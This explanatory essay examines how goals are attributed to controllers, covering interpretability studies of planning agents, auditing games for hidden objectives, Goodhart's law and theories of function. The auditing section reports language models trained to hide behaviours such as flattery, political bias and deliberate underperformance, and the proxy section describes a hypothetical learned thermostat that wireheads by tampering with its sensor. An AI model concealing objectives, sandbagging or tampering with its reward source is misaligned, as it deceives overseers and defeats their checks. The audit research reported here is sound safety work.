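Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get a box permanently stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban well on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. Earlier researchers had noticed that the network solved more puzzles if it had extra time before its first move, which suggests planning, but learned rules of thumb might also have benefited from the extra time.

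Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones trained only on the board. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, sometimes several at once, and the network appeared to abandon routes that turned out to be blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait for five moves.

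A probe can find information that the network never uses. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this point about language models and recommends changing the internal states and measuring the effect. Bush and colleagues did this in 200 puzzles where the player could take a short or a long route, and in another 200 where a box could be moved along a short or a long route. They added the probes' directions to the activations to make the network plan the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the puzzle by the long route, compared with when they added directions from untrained probes at a similar size.

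| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for untrained probes varied greatly between probes, but the difference is large in most cases, which is strong evidence that the network acts on the plans. The edits changed its plan but not its goal, since a run counted as a success only if the network still put every box on a target.

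Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a Sokoban network of this general kind. Certain channels store the direction in which a box will be pushed from each square, and learned connections extend the routes these directions form one step at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

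This comes close to the search that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind, and nobody programmed it. It is less clear what serves as the objective. The network extends routes backward from the targets and retracts them from obstacles, but it may have no separate part that scores them.

### A language model's map of its maze

Arghal and colleagues also looked inside GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that sometimes picked up useless keys in their text mazes. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games and sometimes followed this association instead of its instructions. In the mazes with two equally good routes, individual moves were more accurate when a key was present (76.0%, against 74.3% without one), but the model reached the goal less often (71.4%, against 75.5%). Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so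 the model's mistakes did not come from a simple preference for one direction.

A model may make a wrong move because it is not pursuing the goal or because it has misjudged where things are. To distinguish these cases, Arghal and colleagues tried to decode the model's map of the maze. They trained a small neural network as a probe. Given some of the model's activations and the coordinates of a square, it predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. It was right about 70% of the time. In 11 × 11 mazes its accuracy reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, which suggests the model does not store the map in a simple form. The decoded maps were blurred, often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal. Even in the largest mazes, though, the best guess for the goal or the agent was on average less than two steps from its true position.

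Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were optimal on the map. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a sensible way to separate goals from beliefs, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In open space, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to the goal. If the decoded map puts the goal on the wrong side, a random move that is wrong in the real maze has a good chance of being optimal on the map. The model also evidently had better information about its surroundings than the probe recovered. Of the moves that were wrong on the map, 87% were right in the real maze when the maze was small and 61% when it was large. Overall, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal in the real maze,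 compared with 82.5% on the map.

The researchers also decoded plans from the model's activations. A probe predicted the next move 41.5% of the time from activations recorded just before the model's written reasoning and 66.5% of the time from those recorded just after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map, however, fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from the layout of the maze towards the next action.

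Their interventions mostly failed. They took pairs of small mazes that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal first move in common, and copied activations from one maze's run into the other's. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, whether they copied the activations for the whole maze, for only the altered squares, or for the places where the probes had found the map. Copying all the layers at once changed the move, but according to the main text, only for the activations for the maze itself and those immediately before the answer.

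Copying every layer's activations for the maze replaces nearly everything the model has computed about it, so the model unsurprisingly then acts as if it were in the other maze. The failures with single layers are more informative, because they suggest that the model keeps the information in many places at once and that a map can be readable in one layer without the model depending on that copy. The probe had no category for keys, so the maps cannot show whether the model represented a useless key as something worth reaching.

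### A goal moved from one program to another

Interventions worked much better in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model that writes code, a list of two to four small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They wanted to find which attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, carried the next task. They searched for heads whose outputs could transfer a task from one programming language to another, and selected 122.

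The model could correctly describe the coming task over 90% of the time from these heads' outputs alone, taken at the indentation before a new line of code. When the researchers copied those outputs into an unfinished C++ program, the model usually carried out the Python program's task in C++, with a success rate of about 87%. Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches. Copying the outputs is more like turning a dial than editing the cheese channels was, because it changed the model's task and left the model to produce suitable code.

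The model also keeps its next task outside the 122 heads. When Sen Sharma and colleagues prevented the other heads in the upper layers from reading the task, the model still did it. But the model could also mostly do the task when they blocked the 122 heads from reading it instead. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked a broader set of 250 heads.

Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the code written so far and works out what remains. This resembles a feedback loop, with the instructions as the reference value and the program as the reading. Unlike a thermostat, though, the model doesn't seem to hold a setting from one moment to the next. The researchers also report that models of this size do not reliably persist when something unexpected gets in their way. A thermostat does have that kind of persistence, which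 philosophers such as Nagel considered essential to a goal.

### Audits for hidden objectives

In these studies, the researchers knew what they were looking for. An auditing game is a harder test, because investigators have to identify something that other researchers trained into a model and trained it to conceal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such games. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward and to hide this objective, and three of four teams discovered it. In the other game, investigators who could see only the models' outputs could not identify the models that deliberately underperformed. Games with human teams are slow, and nobody can repeat them once the players know the answer, so these results rest on very few attempts.

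Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI investigator and ran far more trials. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, flattery, and giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Some versions learned from example conversations and others from invented documents describing the behaviour. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

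| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, in many variations | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model writes in the user's place, in many variations | 53.2% |
| Openings that the model has to continue, in many variations | 51.6% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not look inside the model. Five of the tools that read or altered activations raised the investigator's success rate, on average, from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but they made the investigator slightly worse on the models trained most strongly against confessing. Altering activations to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

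Internal evidence sometimes helped the investigator find the answer. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics. The topics included AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about policy. But two of the tools that used only prompts succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

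These results measure a tool together with one fairly weak investigator, which often failed to use good evidence when it had it, so they do not show that internals are uninformative. A different investigator might do better with the same activations. Many of the hidden behaviours are also habits rather than goals, such as becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt that looking inside is always better. Like the lamp beside the thermostat's sensor, the successful prompts put the model in conditions it would not normally meet, and so revealed what ordinary conversation had hidden.

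### Internal states and their labels

Defenders of the claim that steering is the only evidence can reply that a researcher has no basis for calling an internal state a goal except its effect on behaviour, so the evidence from inside is indirect behavioural evidence. The studies largely support the first part of this reply. Mini and colleagues confirmed their cheese channels by checking the network's moves. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on the player's later actions. Sheshadri and colleagues verified that they had implanted a hidden behaviour by testing whether the model showed it.

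Rajcic and Søgaard add that looking inside the controller does not remove the problem of granularity. A probe that detects "cheese" in a mouse's brain would not show how specific the mouse's goal is. What a probe finds also depends on how the researcher interprets the internal states. The second thermostat's circuit, for example, finds the gain with the lowest stored number. An engineer who labels that number "discomfort" will say that the thermostat minimises discomfort, while one who labels it "comfort" will say that it seeks the least comfortable room and misjudges which rooms are comfortable. Both descriptions fit the same circuit, and only the thermostat's effect on the room makes the first more sensible.

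However, the second half of the reply does not follow. An engineer who knows what the dial does can predict the room's temperature next winter by reading it, without a record of any winter. The two thermostats that behave identically everywhere still differ in how they respond when someone changes the stored weight. A defender could count that response as behaviour too, but the claim would then be true of almost any physical property, and it would no longer be the claim that an observer can only watch a system steer.

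Internal evidence is most useful when behaviour alone cannot separate a controller's beliefs from its goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes three related problems. Planning produces a policy from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model. The paper's own result recovers a capable agent's world model from its policy and goal. Finding any one of the policy, goal and world model requires the other two. An observer who has only the policy can therefore always reconcile a candidate goal with the behaviour by attributing a suitable false belief to the controller, as with the reversed heater.

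Decoding the language model's beliefs from its internals would remove that freedom. If a probe showed that the model represented the maze correctly when it turned towards a useless key, an observer could no longer explain the detour as a mistake about where the goal was. Arghal and colleagues' method is designed for this kind of question, but it needs a more precise decoded map and evidence that the model acts on that map.

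## Where a proxy could differ from a true objective

With a lamp beside its sensor, the thermostat kept the sensor reading at 19.25 °C while the room cooled to 14.25 °C. This showed that the thermostat controls the reading, but not that it should have been controlling anything else. Calling the reading a proxy, a quantity controlled in place of another that it normally tracks, requires the further assumption that the thermostat should have controlled that other quantity.

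### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) suggests that people have interpreted the law so widely that its meaning may now be ambiguous. It defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between the optimiser's intended goal and the proxy it uses for that goal.

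Goodhart's original wording applies to the thermostat without mentioning a goal. If someone sets a heater at random, a log will show higher room temperatures when the heater's output is higher. Once a thermostat controls the heater, the log will show higher output when the room is cooler, so control has destroyed the original regularity. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition covers this case only if somebody was using the heater's output as a proxy for something they wanted.

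They distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking a high value of the proxy also picks errors in its favour | A team that picks the tallest basketball player rarely gets the best one |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds for ordinary values fails for extreme ones | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits |
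| Causal | The optimiser's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal | A teacher raises test scores by altering them |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | People breed cobras to claim a reward for dead ones |

The regressional effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a shop tests each thermostat for a week, and the score is the thermostat's quality plus luck with the weather. If quality and luck both follow normal distributions with an average of 0 and the same spread, then

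expected quality = score / 2

A thermostat that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2, and the gap widens as the score rises. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is just the obvious fact that people can't perfectly optimise what they can't perfectly measure. The score is still a good measure in the shop, because a higher score means a better thermostat on average.

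The objection is fair for this shop, but it can fail when a few tests have very large errors. Suppose one test in a thousand has a fault that adds 50 points. Nearly every thermostat that scores above 40 then scores that high because of the fault, and these thermostats are on average no better than the rest, so choosing the top score is useless. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* describes a further problem, that selecting or rewarding on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that tends to make the proxy worse. If manufacturers learned how the shop ran its tests, they could design thermostats to score well on them, which would make the scores less informative.

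Extremal and causal failures can look alike. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* distinguishes them with the example of filling a cup, where a high water level is the measure of success. Overfilling the cup until it spills is an extremal failure. Breaking the cup by moving it against a wall to catch more water is a causal failure, and it takes very little optimisation because one careless movement is enough.

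### The score a selection process computes

Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model is a selection process. A regulator, their word for whoever is optimising, cannot act on the goal directly and so permits only states whose proxy value is above some threshold. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski gives a filter like this as the simplest example of selection. The proxy is the score that the filter uses, so an observer does not have to infer it.

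The previous section's second thermostat, which stores a comfort cost and recalculates its gain every morning, also computes such a score. In the leaky house, its estimate of heat loss is out of date. The table gives the total comfort cost for a room that starts 1 degree from its settled temperature.

| Gain | Cost the thermostat calculates | Actual cost in the leaky house |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.93 | 1.56 |
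| 1.9 | 1.90 | 1.58 |

The thermostat chooses 1.9 over 1.6 because 1.9 has the lower calculated cost, although 1.6 would have a slightly lower actual cost in the house. The calculated cost is the proxy and the actual cost is the true objective, and an engineer can measure the difference between them.

Even here, the engineer has assumed a purpose for the calculation. Demski noted that the score a selection process receives may be either the true objective or a proxy. Deciding which requires interpreting what the process is for, perhaps based on how and why somebody set it up. If the thermostat were part of a museum display about the original house, 1.9 would be the right answer. A selection process therefore provides only one of the two objectives without interpretation.

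### Demski's argument

Demski's comment on Manheim's post argued that a controller does not provide even one. His reasoning can be set out in four steps:

1. In every kind of Goodhart failure, a system clearly optimises a proxy that differs from a true objective.
2. An observer attributes a goal to a controller because the controller steers the world into a narrow range of outcomes.
3. The goal is therefore whatever the controller steers towards.
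4. By that standard the controller cannot steer towards the wrong thing, so there is no second objective to compare with the first.

He tentatively concluded that Goodhart's law makes most sense for selection and not for control, except possibly in the case of causal failures. An observer who follows his reasoning would say that the goal of the thermostat with the lamp is a steady sensor reading, and that the thermostat achieves it.

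Philosophers of mind have a similar problem explaining mistaken beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes a crude theory on which a mental state represents whatever causes it. If a small fox makes Joan believe that she sees a cat, the theory implies that her belief was about "a cat or a small fox", and so was true. The same reasoning would make every apparent error correct. Philosophers treat this as a fault because people do make mistakes.

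A critic could treat Demski's third step the same way and reject any definition of a goal under which a controller can never fail. The comparison is only partly convincing, because we have independent reasons to think that Joan can be wrong, but it is less obvious that a thermostat can be. The critic still has to find something other than steering that determines the thermostat's goal.

Demski considered a possible exception, in which a controller contains an explicit utility function that differs from the purpose it was built for. He called this simple value misalignment, or arguably misspecification, and doubted that it was a Goodhart failure. He also couldn't think why a controller would need an explicit utility function unless it ran an internal selection process, such as a planning algorithm. The Goodhart concept would then apply to that process, as it does to the thermostat that recalculates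 its gain.

Reinforcement learning was another exception, because a learning system responds to a particular form of feedback that an observer doesn't have to guess. Such a system can fail by "wireheading", or interfering with the source of its reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Demski had never been comfortable placing wireheading among the four kinds. He thought causal failures could occur in selection too, but only when the selection was used to run a controller with a faulty model of its own effects.

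### The rocket and the reply

Demski was responding to an example in which Manheim divided a rocket programme into selection on the ground and control in flight. Designers can easily compare thousands of simulated rockets and trajectories without changing the world. They might choose a path that saves fuel by swinging around the sun but kills the astronauts, because the model left out the astronauts' safety. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* adds a rocket whose designers cut its weight so much that they create a weakness that appears only in untested conditions. Too many test launches can also leave debris that endangers later tests.

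A guidance system in flight has a narrow goal that its designers have already chosen, so Manheim expected it to have fewer regressional failures. But it can't return to the launch pad and try again. He therefore considered causal failures more serious for control, since an action that changes the situation may be irreversible and leave the system working from a model that no longer applies.

Manheim replied to Demski that in a control system any divergence between intent and outcome is an alignment issue. He agreed that this makes over-optimisation different in control and selection, but still thought the connections were worth studying. Demski then softened his claim from saying that the four categories should not be applied to controllers to saying that applying them was more complicated. He explained that in selection the system can access the proxy but not the true value, which makes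 it clearer what it means to point the system at a proxy.

Manheim's reply is correct, but the intent he refers to belongs to the people who planned the mission. The guidance system steers towards the path it was given, so it succeeds by that standard even if the path kills the crew. Demski's argument therefore still holds for a controller considered alone. A second objective has to come from something other than the controller's steering, and there are several possible sources.

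### What the owner or designer intended

The obvious candidate for the true objective is what somebody wanted from the thermostat. The evidence for this is what people say, write, complain about and are willing to pay for. An owner who was happy with the room at 19 °C and comes home to find it at 14.25 °C will say the thermostat has failed by nearly 5 degrees.

The designer may disagree. Suppose that, according to the manual, the thermostat holds the sensor reading close to the dial setting and the owner should keep lamps away from the sensor. With the lamp on, the reading is 0.75 °C below the dial setting, slightly closer than before, when it was 1 °C below. The thermostat has done what the designer intended, and whoever put the lamp there made the mistake.

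Owners may also want several things at once, such as a warm room and a low bill. The lamp cut the heater's output by a quarter, which would please an owner who was away for the week and worried about the bill. An owner who has never considered the choice between a cold room and a large bill may have no settled intention that the thermostat's behaviour could conflict with. Asking the owner still provides the best evidence available, but the owner may work out an answer only when asked.

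### The training signal

For a learned controller, the training signal is another candidate, and the evidence for it is the code that calculates the reward and the instruments that code uses. Ordinary thermostats have no training signal, but suppose a company trains one with a reward that falls as its sensor reading moves away from 20 °C and as the heater works harder. The company also connects the lamp to the controller.

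On a freezing day, holding the reading at 20 °C takes 2 °C per hour of heating without the lamp. With the lamp on, it takes only 1.5 °C per hour, but the room is at 15 °C. If the reward doesn't penalise the lamp's electricity use, a successful learner will switch the lamp on and leave it on. This is a simple form of wireheading. The learner earns more reward than before, so it has failed only by the standard of someone who wanted a warm room.

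The company could instead calculate the reward from a separate thermometer in the middle of the room. If nobody used the lamp during training, the thermometer and the sensor would always have agreed, and the controller might have learned to rely on its own sensor. If someone then switched on the lamp, the room would get cold and the reward would fall. In this case, the training signal does provide a second objective, and the controller has failed to learn it, like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

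Demski's exception for reinforcement learning fits a system that is still learning. His reason for the exception no longer applies after training ends, because a fixed policy doesn't respond to reward. *Selection vs Control* points out that effective controllers often come from a search, as when engineers train a network to control a robot in a physics simulation. The search uses an explicit score to choose the controller. An engineer can say exactly how far the finished controller falls short of that score, but the controller does not necessarily pursue it.

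### What selection favoured

Biologists say that a damaged heart is failing to do its job, although nobody designed it and it shows no sign of steering towards anything else. Many philosophers explain this by the heart's history. In 1973, Larry Wright discussed the sense in which hearts are there to pump blood. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later defended theories that a thing's function is roughly what things of its type were selected for. On Neander's account, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of that type did that helped their owners survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that organ.

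This is a promising answer to Demski because it separates what a thing does from what it is supposed to do, without relying on anyone's intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pineal gland that is too damaged to secrete melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. Supporters of these theories regard a function as a historical fact, so "supposed" need not imply a moral demand. They agree that any conclusion about what someone ought to do requires a further premise.

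Millikan allows functions to come from kinds of selection other than natural selection, so a thermostat can have one. Millikan also allows a new device to derive its function from whatever produced it. Suppose a factory kept making one model because it kept customers' rooms warm, and dropped models that didn't. The surviving model's function would then be to keep rooms warm, and it would be failing at that when the lamp was on. The evidence for this function is in the design's history, so two physically identical thermostats could have different functions if customers had kept buying them for different reasons.

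However, the history may not settle the matter. Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets and are harmed by oxygen. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, which in their habitat also leads down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards to their death.

This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate water without oxygen, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are working perfectly. Selection favoured magnets that followed the field because following it led the bacteria to the safe sediment. The thermostat's function is ambiguous in the same way. It kept customers' rooms warm by keeping its sensor reading steady, so both effects helped to sell it.

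Dretske first replied that a creature represents a distant feature only if it can learn new ways of detecting it. Adding another detector would not be enough. For example, a thermostat could average two sensors, one of them in the study. A lamp that warmed the first sensor by 5 °C would raise the average by only 2.5 °C, and on a freezing day the room would settle at about 16.6 °C. But the thermostat might still have the function of controlling something near it, the average of the two readings. Dretske argued that if a thermostat could keep learning to use new sensors, no fixed list of readings could take the place of the room's temperature.

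Philosophers disagree about whether Dretske's learning requirement works. It seems to imply that a creature with only innate senses could never be mistaken about anything at a distance. Dretske later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

Millikan replies by considering the mechanism that uses the signal. A frog's visual system sends a signal to the mechanism that shoots out its tongue. That mechanism's function is to get food into the frog, and in the past it succeeded when the signal coincided with food. Light reflected from a fly does not feed a frog, so the signal is about food. The same reasoning suggests that the signal from the bacteria's magnets is about safe water, because swimming down helped their ancestors only when safe water was there. The thermostat's sensor sends its signal to the heater, which helped to sell the thermostat by warming rooms. The signal is therefore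 supposed to match the room temperature, and the lamp makes it wrong.

This reply works for the lamp, but critics argue that it can give a signal a meaning too remote from what triggers it. An infected fly doesn't benefit the frog, and neither does a fly with a crow beside it, so the frog's signal might have to mean uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan's answer, which critics have also disputed, is that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so its visual system can't have the function of detecting their absence.

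Paul Pietroski invented a species called the kimu to make a related objection. A mutation lets some kimu see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise or red flowers. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's inner state is about the absence of predators, not red, which seems wrong.

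A thermostat could have a similar history. If customers in a cold region bought the model only because it stopped their pipes from freezing, its function would be to protect the pipes. Pipes don't freeze at 14.25 °C, so the thermostat with the lamp would be doing its job. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that no existing account solves the indeterminacy problem and proposes a version based on explanation.

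Selected function gives some controllers a second objective that doesn't depend on their present steering, and Demski's argument does not rule this out. But the lamp case counts as a failure only if the controller was selected for its effect on the room, rather than on the sensor or the pipes. Anyone deciding among these will often end up asking what the customers wanted, which is again a question about the owner's intention.

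### The number inside

The remaining candidate is an objective written inside the controller, such as the dial setting. An engineer can find it by opening the case and checking which values affect the temperature the room settles at. The dial's setting of 20 refers to the sensor's reading, because the circuit compares the dial only with the sensor. By this standard, the thermostat with the lamp misses by 0.75 °C and has no other fault. A "room temperature" label beside the dial would be evidence of what the designer intended, but it would have no effect on the circuit.

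The candidates can now be compared on the same cold afternoon:

| Second objective | Evidence for it | Thermostat with the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Owner wants the room at 19 °C | Asking the owner | Misses by 4.75 °C |
| Designer promised a steady sensor | The manual | Does what was promised |
| Reward from the thermostat's own sensor | The reward code | Does well |
| Reward from a thermometer across the room | The reward code | Does badly |
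| Function of warming rooms | Why people kept making and buying it | Fails |
| Function of protecting pipes | Why people kept making and buying it | Succeeds |
| Dial setting | The circuit | Misses by 0.75 °C |

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and co-authors sorted some of these objectives in a post that Vika (2018) announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*. They divided technical AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, the same three headings that Rudner and Toner (2021) use in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Under specification, they distinguished three types. The ideal specification perfectly describes what the designer wants, the design specification is the objective the designer states for the system, and the revealed specification is the objective an observer would recover from the system's behaviour.

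"Building safe artificial intelligence" calls a gap between the ideal and design specifications a design problem, and a gap between the design and revealed specifications an emergent problem. The table applies this distinction to three failures. The faulty thermostat holds its sensor near 27 °C whatever the dial setting.

| | Ideal | Design | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat with the lamp | Room near 19 °C | Sensor near the dial setting | Sensor near the dial setting |
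| Faulty thermostat | Room near 19 °C | Sensor near the dial setting | Sensor near 27 °C |
| CoinRun agent | Reach the coin | Reward for reaching the coin | Reach the end of the level |

The lamp's failure is a design problem, because the designer used the sensor to stand for the room. The other two failures are emergent problems. In these terms, Demski's point is that an observer who knows a controller only by its steering has only the revealed specification. The ideal and design specifications come from people, so to learn them the observer has to ask those people or read what they wrote.

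Researchers can avoid the difficulty by writing down two objectives before the experiment starts. Ortega, Everitt and colleagues (2017) did this in a set of small test environments for learning agents. Each environment has a reward that the agent observes and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures the behaviour the researchers want. They call it a specification problem when the two functions differ, and a robustness problem when the functions are the same but the agent still does badly. The researchers can be certain of the second objective only because they chose it.

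The two schemes classify the CoinRun agent's failure differently. Ortega and colleagues would class it as a robustness problem because the agent's reward was correct. In the 2018 scheme, it would be an emergent specification problem because the agent's behaviour differed from what the reward specified.

### What to call the divergence

Manheim and Garrabrant count a failure as Goodhart only if optimisation causes the proxy and the goal to diverge. The error caused by a lamp beside an ordinary thermostat does not qualify, since the sensor was 5 °C warmer than the room even when the heater was jammed. Raising the gain from 1.9 to 3.9 would bring the room to about 14.6 °C, so controlling the reading more strongly would help a little. Moving the lamp or the sensor would fix the problem.

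The learned thermostat that switches on its own lamp fits the definition as a causal failure, because it breaks the link between sensor and room to earn more reward. Disconnecting the lamp, or measuring the temperature somewhere the controller can't affect so easily, would be safer than training the thermostat less. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, so less training might help. But the broken cup is a reason not to rely on this, since one flick of a switch is enough to break the link.

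Suppose instead that a landlord locks the dial at 20 °C and a tenant puts an ice pack on the sensor, cooling it by 5 °C. On a freezing day the room settles at 23.75 °C. This is closest to an adversarial failure, because the tenant exploits the landlord's proxy for a goal the landlord doesn't share. Moving the sensor would not be enough if the tenant could find it again. The thermostat follows the same control law as in the case of the forgotten lamp, so its behaviour alone would not show which kind of failure had occurred.

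"Misspecification" also has a narrow and a broad meaning. DeepMind (2022) distinguishes specification gaming, in which a system exploits a poor choice of reward, from goal misgeneralisation, which is how the CoinRun agent failed. But DeepMind (2020) used "task specification" broadly enough to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. In that broader sense, training the agent only in levels with the coin at the end was a mistake in the specification.

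The choice of usage matters little as long as the designer repairs the right thing. A designer told that CoinRun was misspecified might rewrite a reward function that already rewards reaching the coin, when the agent needed levels with the coin in other places. "Misalignment" covers all these cases because it means only that the outcome differs from what somebody intended. But an engineer told only that the thermostat was misaligned would still have to find out whose intention it failed to meet, and whether to move the lamp, disconnect it or lock the sensor away from the tenant.
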